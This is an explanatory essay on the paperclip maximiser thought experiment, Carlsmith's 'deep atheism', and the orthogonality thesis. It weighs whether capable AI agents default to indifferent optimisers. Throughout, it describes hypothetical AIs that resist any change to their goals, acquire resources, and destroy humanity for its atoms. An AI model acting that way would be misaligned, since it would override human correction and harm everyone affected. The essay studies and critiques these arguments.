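# Deep atheism and the paperclipper: is an indifferent optimiser the default for capable agents?

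## The paperclip maximiser and four meanings of "default"

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a machine that is far cleverer than any human and wants only as many paperclips as possible. The machine turns the Earth and then parts of space over to making them. Philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the story to argue about whether people should expect a capable agent to care about anyone else if nobody takes special trouble over what it wants.

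People who expect a capable agent not to care about others use "paperclipper" as a general term, taken from the story of the paperclip maximiser. It means any capable agent that pursues something worthless to others and does not value them for their own sake. The machine that makes paperclips is the best-known example. A paperclipper is dangerous because it is an indifferent optimiser, which neither hates others nor cares about them and treats them only as means or obstacles.

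### Goals, final and instrumental

An agent is anything that chooses among actions based on their likely results, such as a woman deciding how to spend a free Saturday. Suppose all she wants from the day is time in the water. At the near beach, she would certainly get twenty minutes before the tide goes out. At the far beach, she would get an hour if the coast road is open and nothing if it is closed, and the two are equally likely.

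A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Hers counts minutes of swimming. The near beach has an expected score of 20 and the far beach has 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30, so she drives to the far one. Optimisation is the search for the action with the highest expected score.

The swim is her final goal, something she wants for its own sake. Petrol and an early start are instrumental goals, because she wants them only to get to the water. If a friend offers her a lift, she stops wanting petrol but still wants to swim.

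The paperclip maximiser is simpler than almost any person. In *Paperclip maximizer*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines its utility function as proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. In symbols, U = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …, where each t is the time one paperclip exists. A clip that lasts a year counts for as much as two that last six months each, and nothing else counts. The agent need not be a perfect reasoner. Yudkowsky requires only that when it has worked out the consequences of two actions, it always prefers the one from which it expects more paperclips.

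### Where the paperclips came from

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Nick Bostrom, 2003) tells the paperclip story in two short passages. The paper is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The first passage is part of a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies, one of which is that its motives need not resemble human ones. It might serve humanity willingly, with no wish to free itself, or it might just as well have a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and fight any attempt to change it. In the second passage, which is about risks, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system, and the machine starts transforming first the Earth and then more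 and more of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

A paperclip maximiser would resist a change of goal because changing its goal is itself an action, which it judges by the goal it has now. If it took up stamp collecting, there would be fewer paperclips in the universe, so it would rate that option badly. Bostrom makes the general argument to reassure readers that a machine that starts out friendly has no reason to rid itself of its friendliness. He restricts the argument to agents with a clearly identified top goal, and he doubts that human beings have one.

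People now tell the story a little differently. In *Paperclips and the End of the World* (2026), from the trade publication TDWI, Bostrom's machine is "given a single goal" and eventually uses the atoms in human bodies. In the 2003 paper, the goal results from a design blunder, and neither paperclip passage mentions human atoms, though Bostrom allows elsewhere that a superintelligence could kill off all other agents. He did not offer the paperclips as a forecast, and he ended by arguing that the overall risk would be smallest if people built superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible.

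It is disputed whether Bostrom had the idea first. On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to the extropians mailing list, a discussion group for enthusiasts of future technology, about hostile AIs with nothing to them except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began at the end of July, and it seems to have gone up on his website within days. Yudkowsky therefore described the idea publicly more than four months before Bostrom did, but Bostrom may still have had it first, since people write conference papers well before they present them.

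Yudkowsky told the writer Sam Harris on a podcast that he came up with the paperclip maximiser first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). He also believes that he wrote an even earlier message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Editors of the wiki on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this discussion takes place, have changed their attribution over time. According to the edit history of *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, they first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and then Yudkowsky's post to the mailing list.

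Independent invention would not be surprising, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been arguing about the underlying question for years. In an exchange on the same list, Yudkowsky (1998) held that if something really is the moral thing to do, superintelligent beings will be bound by the reasoning that shows it. Bostrom objected that he was not at all certain superintelligence implies being moral, and he pointed to very intelligent humans who are also very wicked.

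### A foolish request or a failure of training

People draw two different lessons from the paperclips, and the difference matters for what follows.

In the more familiar version of the story, a factory owner tells a machine to make paperclips, without qualification, and it turns the universe into paperclips. The machine has done what he said, so the remedy is to choose goals more carefully. AI researchers call this kind of failure outer misalignment, in which the goal people specify differs from the goal they meant.

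The other lesson is that a machine can end up with a goal nobody chose. A LessWrong essay, *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, illustrates this with a man, John, and an AI, Mary. John asks Mary for ten paperclips and she makes mountains of them, which could still be the result of a badly worded request. But when he then asks for a million dollars and a holiday in Bali, she ignores him and keeps making paperclips. Better wording won't help, because some quirk of her architecture and training data has made her want paperclips. This is inner misalignment, in which a system acquires a different goal from the one its makers tried to give it.

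Yudkowsky has since stated that he originally meant the inner failure. The wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, which records his statement, changed its name for this reason. A "squiggle" is a tiny molecular structure shaped something like a paperclip, and nobody would ask for a universe full of them. The idea is that training leaves the system with a goal that looks random to humans, and that the most efficient way to satisfy it, per gram of matter, is a tiny repeated pattern.

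His March 2003 post is thin evidence for either reading, because the remark about paperclips does not explain how the machines got their goal. He used it instead to argue that the goal strikes people as stupid only because they judge it with their whole moral make-up. Bostrom's example, in which programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, is closer to the outer failure. Some readers of the wiki complained that the new name stands for a new idea, and that they had seen no argument that squiggles were a more likely result than paperclips or anything else.

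The inner failure is the more troubling of the two when we ask what to expect. People can avoid the paperclippers that come from foolish requests by making sensible requests, but good intentions and careful wording are not enough if training can produce paperclippers whatever anyone requests.

### Indifference, and "paperclips" in the wide sense

Neither lesson requires the machine to bear any ill will. In Yudkowsky's famous line, the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it has another use for the matter in your body.

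To distinguish indifference from malice, let an agent's utility be U = P + wH, where P counts paperclips and H measures how well human beings are doing. An agent with positive w cares about people and will give up some paperclips for their sake, while an agent with negative w bears them malice and will give up some paperclips to hurt them. The paperclipper has w = 0, so it would not give up a single paperclip to harm anyone or to spare anyone. Similarly, the woman driving to the beach kills many insects on her windscreen, but she has nothing against them and doesn't consider them when choosing which beach to visit.

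An indifferent agent can still be lethal if it is powerful. Yudkowsky told the economist Bryan Caplan that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, which is the paperclips your atoms could have become. Caplan (2016), who printed Yudkowsky's claims with his own replies, granted at least that AIs are not "automatically nice". The *Squiggle Maximizer* entry goes further and claims that an AI nobody specifically programmed to be benevolent is almost as dangerous as one designed to be malevolent.

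The argument doesn't depend on paperclips. The same entry explains that they serve as the example because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser and nobody has strong feelings about them. It then repeats the argument with goals that sound better. An optimiser whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could succeed by vaporising every human being. One whose only goal was to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, might convert all available matter into computers. One whose goal was to produce as many smiles as possible could rearrange people's faces.

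In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) uses "paperclips" more broadly, to mean whatever results when intense optimisation drives the universe in some "as-good-as-random direction". In this sense, an outcome is paperclips to you if, by your standards, it is worth about as much as matter arranged at random. It might contain no metal, and might even be intricate and delightful to the agent that made it. This meaning depends on who is judging, so the same future could be paperclips to one person and a triumph to another.

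### What "default" can mean

To call the indifferent optimiser the default for capable agents sounds like making one claim. It could be any of these:

- A paperclipper is possible. Nothing in logic or in the nature of intelligence rules it out. Bostrom's remark that an AI with such a goal seems "perfectly possible" makes this claim and no stronger one.
- Paperclippers are typical among conceivable goals. If someone could list every goal an agent might have, most entries on the list would be worthless to everybody else and would give nobody else any weight.
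- Ordinary training produces paperclippers without special effort. Developers who build capable systems in the usual way, and who take no particular pains to instil care, end up with one.
- Paperclippers are left over after reflection and competition. Agents may start with all sorts of motives, but they examine those motives and settle the conflicts between them, and rival agents squeeze one another out. Indifferent optimisers are what remains at the end.

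A claim about the default can be true in one of these senses and false in another. For example, a programmer can make a chess program that plays skilfully to lose by taking a strong program that searches for the moves most likely to win and having it search for the moves most likely to lose. But ordinary training rewards the program for winning games, so it doesn't produce skilful losers. Calling the losing program "the default" would be right if it meant that such a program could exist, but wrong if it meant that chess programmers should expect to get one.

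Counting conceivable goals does not show which goals training will produce. Nearly all possible ways to rank the final positions of a chess game have nothing to do with checkmate (one could rank them by the number of pawns left on white squares). A program indifferent to winning is therefore typical among conceivable programs, yet training produces programs that try to win. Chess is an easy case because every game ends with a clear result to reward. Whether training would also produce care is a question about training that counting goals cannot answer.

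These claims are easy to confuse. The *Squiggle Maximizer* entry says that human values seem unlikely to emerge spontaneously in "a generic optimization process". If "generic" means picked at random from all conceivable processes, this is a claim about what is typical. If it means the sort of process developers actually run, it is a claim about ordinary training, which needs different evidence.

### The argument, premise by premise

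Yudkowsky makes the case for expecting paperclippers in much of his writing. In his essays, Carlsmith draws out many of its commitments, which he regards as open to question. The case has five premises.

1. Nature and intelligence do not guarantee goodness. No benevolent power stands behind the world, so the fact that nature produced something, or that the thing is clever, is no reason to trust it. Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), calls this mistrust "deep atheism".
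2. Intelligence does not settle goals. This is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, states as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.
3. Ordinary training does not reliably produce care. Training checks a system's behaviour on a limited range of cases. Many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour on those cases, and plenty of them give other people no weight.
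4. A capable agent without care takes what others need. Agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as matter, energy and their own survival (the claim known as instrumental convergence), and human beings depend on some of the same things.
5. The resulting future is nearly worthless. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky writes that a future not shaped by goals with a detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth".

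The conclusion is that capable agents will be paperclippers, and the future they make will be paperclips in the wide sense, unless someone makes a special effort to prevent this and succeeds. "Default" here usually means what ordinary training produces. Another version relies on reflection. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Carlsmith quotes, expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of kludges with no clear goal, and thinks that what they finally pursue will depend on exactly how they resolve their internal tensions.

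## Deep atheism: mistrust of nature

Most atheists would accept the argument's first premise, that nature and intelligence do not guarantee goodness, but Carlsmith doubts that all of them have worked out its implications. He calls the denial that a good God made the world "shallow atheism" and considers it the easy part. A person can give up God and still rely on parents, teachers, science or cleverness in much the way a believer relies on God, whereas a deep atheist gives up that kind of reliance too. Carlsmith finds this outlook above all in Yudkowsky's writing, which he partly admires and partly criticises.

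His example of the opposite outlook is Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears for several years and loved them, until one of them killed and ate him and his girlfriend. The director Werner Herzog, who made the film *Grizzly Man* about him, thinks Treadwell failed to take seriously the "overwhelming indifference of Nature". The bear presumably had no grudge against him. For Yudkowsky, as Carlsmith reads him, a mind is only a piece of nature that is good at getting things done, so anyone who mistrusts nature should mistrust bare intelligence as well. (Whether reason could lead a mind to the good is a separate dispute.)

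### From atheism to mistrust

Carlsmith derives this mistrust of nature from shallow atheism, a resolve to see things as they are, and a rule of thumb about priors (the probabilities people assign before looking at the evidence).

Shallow atheism breaks the link between what exists and what is good. If a perfect God made everything, believers have a reason to think there is some good even in dreadful things. Carlsmith thinks the suffering of wild animals is a plainer problem for belief in God than the suffering of children. Believers often explain human suffering by saying that people misused the freedom God gave them, but this can't explain why deer burned alive in forest fires millions of years ago. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis blamed a fallen angel for such suffering, and Carlsmith takes the theologian David Bentley Hart to give much the same answer.

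Rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, call the resolve to see things as they are "scout mindset". A scout cannot dismiss a possibility because it would be horrible. In Bayesian reasoning, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in, every possibility that fits the evidence keeps some probability, and some of those possibilities are very bad. A believer who reasons this way and is 99 per cent sure of a good God still has to give some probability to an evil one, which Lewis came to fear after his wife died.

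None of this justifies mistrust. Someone could look honestly at the world and find that it is safe, her parents are sane and her government is competent. Carlsmith therefore separates the general point that nothing comes with a guarantee from claims about how far to trust particular things. He complains that Yudkowsky conflates the two, and often treats people who disagree with him about the facts as if they had failed to face reality.

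The argument for mistrusting nature relies on a rule of thumb about priors. Suppose a detective investigating a murder in a city of a million people starts by asking whether Mortimer Snodgrass did it. If nothing links Snodgrass to the crime, the chance that he is guilty is one in a million, and the detective has no reason to single him out. Rationalists call this mistake "privileging the hypothesis". Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to goodness, since being good is only one of the many ways something could be. Atheists need evidence to favour the hypothesis that something is good, because they lack the believer's reason to favour it in advance.

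### A box of sand

Carlsmith asks the reader to imagine shaking a box of sand and guessing how good the result is. If only a sandcastle counts as good, the safe guess is that the result isn't good.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the box is divided into 100 small columns, each of which ends up either high or low. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Even if a million billion (10¹⁵) of them count as sandcastles, and every pattern is equally likely, the chance of getting a sandcastle is 10¹⁵ divided by 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is less than one in a million billion.

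If being good instead means *not* being a sandcastle, shaking the sand is practically certain to give a good result. Carlsmith applies this to the view that what matters is the absence of suffering. Most possible arrangements of matter do not suffer, so people who hold this view should expect, on priors, that the world will be fine. He points out that this makes suffering-focused ethics, which sounds gloomy, the optimistic view, at least until its supporters observe the suffering that actually exists. By their standard, a universe of paperclips with nobody in it would have very little wrong with it.

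So atheism and honesty lead to mistrust only if we also claim that good things are rare among possible things. Yudkowsky accepts this. He thinks value is fragile, and Carlsmith describes him as picky about arrangements of sand.

Even someone that picky should expect plain sand, because a pattern that spelled out a threat would be as particular as a castle, and about as unlikely. The expected result is therefore what Carlsmith calls "blank" rather than evil, though he adds that indifference can easily be its own kind of bad. In the formula U = P + wH, a deep atheist expects an agent with w = 0.

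Carlsmith calls this argument far from rigorous. It relies on the claim that most hypotheses are false, but almost every hypothesis of the form "Snodgrass did not do it" is true. The claim therefore has to be restricted to hypotheses on which things are some *particular* way, and Carlsmith concedes that "particular" may mean only "unlikely on priors", which would make the argument circular.

Counting patterns of sand has the same weakness as counting chess programs, because it leaves out the process that produces them. Sand slides, so shaking tends to level it and tall thin columns collapse. If a child with a bucket had been playing in the box, a sandcastle would be a sensible guess.

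### Yudkowsky on death and foxes

Yudkowsky came to his view through personal loss, not by counting possible arrangements of matter. His brother Yehuda died at nineteen, and in an essay that Carlsmith quotes at length, Yudkowsky wonders how his religious family can make sense of the death when they have to assume that a loving God caused it. He writes that he would call the death evil if any mind had caused or allowed it. Since he thinks no mind did, he concludes, "I do not believe the universe to be evil". He sees the universe as blank, or indifferent, but he is enraged that it permits such things and wants to remake it.

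Yudkowsky also draws the practical lesson that if no one is watching over us, any protection has to come from people, and nobody may assume that someone else is taking care of it. "You are not safe. Ever," he writes. Carlsmith regards the passages on death as the most powerful in Yudkowsky's work. One reader of Carlsmith's essay recalled being jolted by Yudkowsky's *Beyond the Reach of God* despite already being an atheist and knowing that bad things happen, which suggests that a person can believe the first premise for years without feeling its force.

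Yudkowsky's favourite scientific example comes from evolutionary biology. Before the mid-1960s, some serious biologists believed that predators such as foxes have fewer young than they could, so as not to use up prey such as rabbits. But the rabbits a restrained fox leaves alone can be eaten by the cubs of unrestrained foxes, and there are more of those cubs every year.

Restraint can spread only if its benefits go mostly to others who carry the same genes. Yudkowsky gives the condition C/B < F, where C is what a fox loses by holding back, B is what its neighbours gain, and F is the average relatedness between neighbours. If a fox gives up one cub and thereby leaves enough food for ten cubs nearby, C/B is 0.1, so relatedness has to be above 0.1. This can happen, but only under narrow conditions. In one simulation he cites, restrained and selfish animals both persist when restraint lowers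 an animal's fitness by 3 per cent, entirely restrained groups do twice as well as selfish ones, and each group has 25 members. If the groups have 50 members, or restraint lowers fitness by 6 per cent, selfishness takes over completely.

He thinks the biologists went wrong because they started from an outcome they found beautiful and then looked for a reason nature would produce it. This part of his account is sound and clearly illustrates wishful thinking about nature. His final argument, which uses an experiment on beetles, is weaker.

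### What happened to the beetles

Michael Wade's *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976) describes the experiment. Wade kept many separate populations of flour beetles and every 37 days chose which of them would found the next round. He favoured large adult populations in one series and small ones in another, and he also kept a control series. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds the populations selected to be large averaged 178 beetles and those selected to be small averaged 20.

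According to Yudkowsky, the small populations stayed small because the adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae", not because they restrained their breeding. Selecting for small populations thus produced infanticide rather than the restraint a romantic might hope for.

Carlsmith looked up the paper and did not find this result. In its table of averages, adults from the populations selected for being small ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the controls, and at about the same rates as adults from the populations selected for being large. He found nothing specifically about female larvae. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky might have been thinking of a different paper.

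A reader then partly defended Yudkowsky by quoting the body of the paper. The table pools all the populations selected for smallness. On average, these beetles matched or beat the controls on every measured trait that should increase population size, yet their populations were much smaller. Wade called this unexpected and explained it by looking at each population separately. The populations differed significantly from one another on five of the nine traits. Some had more cannibalism than the controls, while others developed more slowly or were less fertile. The reader could not find the claim about female larvae either.

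Goldsby and colleagues say that cannibalism was higher where small groups were favoured, but only in passing, in the introduction to a study of self-replicating computer programs. I would give more weight to the measurements in Wade's own paper.

A weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim therefore survives. Some of the populations became small partly because the adults ate more of the young. In others the beetles bred less or grew up more slowly. Lower fertility is fairly close to what the romantic biologists had imagined, though the beetles were not conserving anything and the experimenter did the selecting. This mixture is good evidence for a blank nature, because selection for small numbers worked by whatever route each population had available, gruesome or mild. For the same reason, it is poor evidence that we should expect the gruesome route.

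### Evidence, and the price of vigilance

Priors matter most when we know nothing else, and evidence can quickly outweigh them. Suppose that the murderer left blood at the scene and that Snodgrass's DNA matches it. If an innocent person has a one in a hundred million chance of matching, we should expect about 0.01 false matches among the other 999,999 people in the city. The odds that Snodgrass is guilty rise from one in a million to about a hundred to one in favour. Carlsmith makes the same point with a car. Hardly any of the ways to arrange atoms produce a car, but a man standing next to his car can easily believe it is there.

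Plenty of what we see in nature supports the mistrust. Some wasps lay their eggs in living caterpillars, which the larvae then eat from the inside, and Darwin could not believe that a kind God had designed such wasps. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. Human beings get cancer and bury their children. Carlsmith thinks evidence like this supports Yudkowsky's case far more strongly than any argument about priors, and it certainly refutes the belief that nature looks after its creatures.

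But there are also good things in the world, and Carlsmith explains why this is more than luck. Evolution shaped human values in the environment people live in, so people tend to value the kinds of things they can find there, such as pleasure, love and friendship. The box of sand is a misleading comparison here because we fix the standard of goodness before shaking the box, so the standard and the result are unrelated. Whether human values have a similar link to an AI's goals depends on how people make the AI.

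Yudkowsky's practical lesson is also open to challenge. Carlsmith reports an objection from the writer Kaj Sotala that vigilance uses up resources, and that the bare possibility of danger does not justify using them. A lifeguard might say that a bay is free of dangerous currents and be wrong one day in a thousand. A swimmer could spend half an hour each day checking for herself. If she caught one in ten of his mistakes, she would catch one every 10,000 days on average, after 5,000 hours of checking. Knowing that the sea can kill her does not settle whether that is worthwhile, because the answer depends on how bad the currents are.

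The same calculation can favour vigilance. If a mistake could kill everyone, even a small probability of one justifies a great deal of checking. But somebody has to estimate that probability and ask whether their own check would improve on the answer they already have. Carlsmith suspects that some of Yudkowsky's mistrust comes from rating everyone else's judgement below his own, which would leave him with no one to rely on.

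Another reader objected to the idea of mistrusting nature. The reader argued that trust and distrust are social emotions, so feeling either towards nature means treating it as a person. This would make a deep atheist closer to religion than an ordinary atheist is. On this view, a consistent atheist would stop attributing thoughts and desires to many things, including governments, companies and AI systems.

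I think this objection is right about some of the language, such as the talk of nature as a mother who eats her babies, but it is weaker against the position itself. People mistrust a rusty ladder because it may not hold, without supposing that it has motives, and a deep atheist can mistrust the world in the same way. Yudkowsky also insists that the universe has no mind.

The objection shows that "indifferent" is ambiguous. A landslide is indifferent to the village below because it has no aims, whereas a paperclipper is indifferent because its aim doesn't include the village. If the villagers build a wall, only the paperclipper will look for a way around it. Landslides and wasps give us reason not to expect protection from nature, but they are weak evidence about what a capable agent will want.

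### The order the universe permits

Michael Nielsen (2025), a physicist by training, gives a more hopeful reply in *Notes on deep atheism*. He agrees that there is no God and that the universe on a large scale looks indifferent or even hostile. But he calls himself an "optimistic cosmist" because the universe allows very small physical systems, such as human beings, to understand their surroundings and improve them, which he thinks we overlook because it is so familiar.

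We can easily imagine universes that nothing inside them could understand or control. But in ours, short, simple theories explain a great deal, and living things can repair and copy themselves and keep evolving. People have used this order to build what Nielsen calls friendly local enclaves, protected by things like immune systems, courts and armies. Several billion people will live past seventy, learn to read and have enough to eat for most of their lives. He counts these as human achievements that rest on deep facts about physics.

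Creatures able to admire a universe's order can only exist in a universe that has some, so we were bound to find it. Nielsen acknowledges this objection but argues that a universe friendly enough to contain us is already remarkably friendly.

A bigger difficulty for the question about paperclippers is that any agent can use this order, whatever its goals. The regularities that let a doctor cure an infection also let a wasp find a caterpillar, and they would let an indifferent optimiser turn a planet into paperclips. Nielsen has shown that good things are achievable, which matters because a deep atheist can easily slide from "nobody will do this for us" to "it can't be done". But he has not shown that good things happen without someone trying to bring them about. Nielsen also writes that the prospect of artificial superintelligence is testing his optimism, and Bostrom has proposed that most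 civilisations may sooner or later discover a technology that destroys them.

Nielsen also doubts that the name "deep atheism" fits. Lewis, in his grief, believed in God but feared that God was cruel, so the term would apply to him even though he was not an atheist. Nielsen's best alternative is "cosmic pessimist", but he is not happy with that either.

### A stance or a claim

Deep atheism may not be something evidence can settle. Nielsen treats it mainly as a stance, which people acquire through temperament, upbringing and experience, and only slightly through argument. A parent who loses a child to cancer barely changes her estimate of the child mortality rate, but her whole attitude to the world may change. To turn the stance into a scientific claim, someone would have to define "friendly" and "hostile" for a universe, and he suspects that both ideas are peculiar to creatures like us,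 since even a shark has little that we would recognise as friendliness.

A reviewer who reread Carlsmith's essay two years after it appeared was more sceptical still, though they found the phrase "deep atheism" useful even after forgetting almost all of the details. The reviewer guessed that whether deep atheism is true lies at or beyond the limit of what people can settle by explicit reasoning, because people cannot fully spell out their values or their most general expectations about reality. A clever writer can argue either side, and the reviewer doubted that anyone's conviction rests on such arguments. The reviewer also advised ordinary people against trying to adopt the stance.

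That seems a fair verdict on the stance as a whole. But the case for expecting paperclippers depends only on the much narrower question of how likely a given process is to produce an agent that cares about others, and people can investigate that.

On the narrower question, deep atheism supplies a starting probability. If all we knew about an agent was that it was capable, and we thought good goals were a small fraction of possible goals, we should not assume that it meant well. This supports the second sense of "default", in which worthless goals are typical among conceivable ones, and puts the burden of proof on people who expect kindness to arise by itself.

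We seldom know so little about an agent, though, and what a process makes need not share its character. Natural selection is indifferent, yet it has produced human parents who would die for their children as well as wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive. To predict which animals care for their young, a biologist would have to know how each species lives and breeds, not just that selection is indifferent.

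## Orthogonality: whether intelligence settles what an agent wants

According to the orthogonality thesis, the second premise of the case for expecting paperclippers, intelligence cannot be relied on to give an agent good goals. Unlike a wasp, which cannot think over what it does to caterpillars, a clever enough agent could think over what it does to people and might then decide to stop. If intelligence reliably led to good goals in this way, people would have much less reason to fear a capable agent, whatever process had produced it.

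### What the thesis claims

Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with intelligence along the bottom and goals up the side, every point would stand for a possible agent. A dim agent and a brilliant one can both want paperclips, and two equally brilliant agents can want different things, such as paperclips and world peace. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which leaves out wisdom and good taste in goals. He allows for an exception, because a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal.

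Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, grants that the orthogonality thesis is false taken literally, and defends a narrower one. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal isn't unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He leaves out less intelligent agents because it is always possible to make a clever agent stupider.

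Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form says that if people could work out how to achieve a goal, then some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. Wanting paperclips brings no difficulty beyond the difficulty of working out how to get them. Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, restates the strong form in terms of the length of a computer program:

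length of agent ≈ length of intelligence + length of goal + a constant

If the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is false, some combinations of intelligence and goal need extra code to work.

Yudkowsky uses the orthogonality thesis to argue both that people can build a kind AI and that an AI they botch will not decide on its own to be kind.

### Possible and likely

The orthogonality thesis supports only the weakest of the four meanings of "default", that a paperclipper is possible. It doesn't establish how likely one is. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal, including one that respects human beings.

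Many readers take the thesis to say more. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this largely to the word "orthogonal", which people often understand as "uncorrelated". In a poll by the essay's author, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a second poll, with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options that were only about what is possible, though an early comment may have swayed them. These tiny samples show that the confusion exists but give little evidence of how common it is.

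On the stronger reading, learning that an agent is clever tells us nothing about what it wants:

P(goal | intelligence) = P(goal)

Even if intelligence and care were entirely unrelated, that would not make paperclippers likely. Suppose developers managed to instil care in 99 of every 100 machines at every level of intelligence. Nearly every clever machine would then care. To conclude that a clever machine almost certainly won't care, we must also assume that its goal is like a random draw from all conceivable goals, which is a claim about how people make machines.

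Some passages in the original papers add to the confusion. For agents that people could build, Armstrong makes the weaker claim that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on final goals. He probably means that it rules out very few goals, but a reader could easily think he means that it makes no goal more likely than another. Bostrom writes that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That may be true, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply it.

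*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists nine ways in which intelligence and goals might be linked. For example, nearly all developers want machines that people can live with, so they may mostly build those. Or a machine might be unable to predict social behaviour well without acquiring something like a sense of social responsibility. Showing that a paperclipper is possible doesn't rule out these links. Armstrong himself says that for people who design AI, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

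### Swapping the evaluator

The best argument that such agents are possible describes how to build one. The agent is a planner in which one part proposes plans, another predicts each plan's results, and an evaluator scores those results with a utility function U. The planner then carries out the plan π with the highest expected score, E[U(result of π)].

Suppose a planner like this runs a workshop. It has a tonne of steel wire and a bending machine that spoils a fifth of the wire unless someone repairs it first. A paperclip takes one gram of wire, and a splint for a broken finger takes ten. The planner considers four plans and makes these predictions:

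| Plan | Paperclips | Splints |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips at once | 800,000 | 0 |
| Repair the machine, then make paperclips | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Make splints at once | 0 | 80,000 |
| Repair the machine, then make splints | 0 | 100,000 |

If the evaluator counts splints, the planner repairs the machine and makes splints. If we replace that evaluator with one that counts paperclips, the planner still repairs the machine but makes paperclips. The predictions in the table stay the same, and so does the skill that went into making them.

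Yudkowsky argues that this holds however clever the planner becomes. He imagines aliens who offer people a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip they make. People could easily work out how many paperclips a policy would produce and search for policies that produce more. They would remember to eat, and would do scientific research if it helped. A machine could answer the same questions, and if its evaluator counts paperclips, it will act on the answers without anybody paying it.

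Both questions are matters of fact, so Yudkowsky thinks that a paperclipper which takes a person apart for their atoms does not disagree with that person about the value of human life. It has correctly worked out that doing so will produce more paperclips, and it never considers what anything is worth.

Armstrong acknowledges that swapping goals is trivial for a machine with a separate evaluator. Humans have no such part to replace, and neither do neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. So he considers other designs. A man with a gun to his head will work hard at whatever the gunman demands, without becoming any less clever. A designer could build a machine that works the same way, with a simple overseer that measures progress towards some goal and a much cleverer part that fears being erased if progress stops.

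Another of his constructions uses an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. The oracle is connected to a machine with human-level intelligence and some goal G. The machine asks the oracle what each of its options would lead to and takes the one that best serves G. Together they amount to a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who thinks no superintelligence could have that goal therefore has to explain why nobody could build the oracle, or why it would stop giving this machine correct answers.

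Armstrong also spells out what follows if no efficient agent with goal G can exist. A human society determined to build one would fail, even with a million years and huge resources. It would also fail if the society itself pursued G, which is hard to believe given the variety of things that human societies have pursued.

These arguments work well against the idea that every superintelligence people design will end up with one of a few goals. He admits that they are weaker against the idea that some large categories of goals are out of reach. He also admits that checking by human-level minds would fail if the machine were superhuman enough to fool any committee of them.

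A cruder argument counts possible minds. If a mind is a string of a million bits, there are two to the power of a million possible minds, and a claim that *no* mind has a certain property has that many chances to be wrong. Yudkowsky concedes that this applies to any property. The argument helps correct the habit of picturing AI as one strange new kind of person, but it gives no reason to expect any particular goal.

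### Goals that strain the thesis

The recipe needs a goal that the evaluator can score and that does not prevent the planner from planning. Some goals fail at least one of these conditions.

An agent that urgently wanted to be stupid could be highly intelligent for a short time, but it would use its intelligence to make itself stupid. Bostrom treats this as a qualification to the orthogonality thesis, and Armstrong doubts that such an agent could have become intelligent in the first place. Armstrong excludes from the thesis every goal that refers to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who admire stupidity. He doesn't exclude wanting *everybody else* to be stupid, since an agent with that goal would have good reason to stay intelligent. He also excludes goals that are too unwieldy to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material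 to write down or twenty years to consult.

Yudkowsky's example of an impossible goal is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. No payment would help anyone do that, so the thesis doesn't imply that an agent could be good at it. But an agent can still have an impossible goal. Armstrong imagines one that wants to disprove *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer B from "A" and "if A, then B". It would soon see that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

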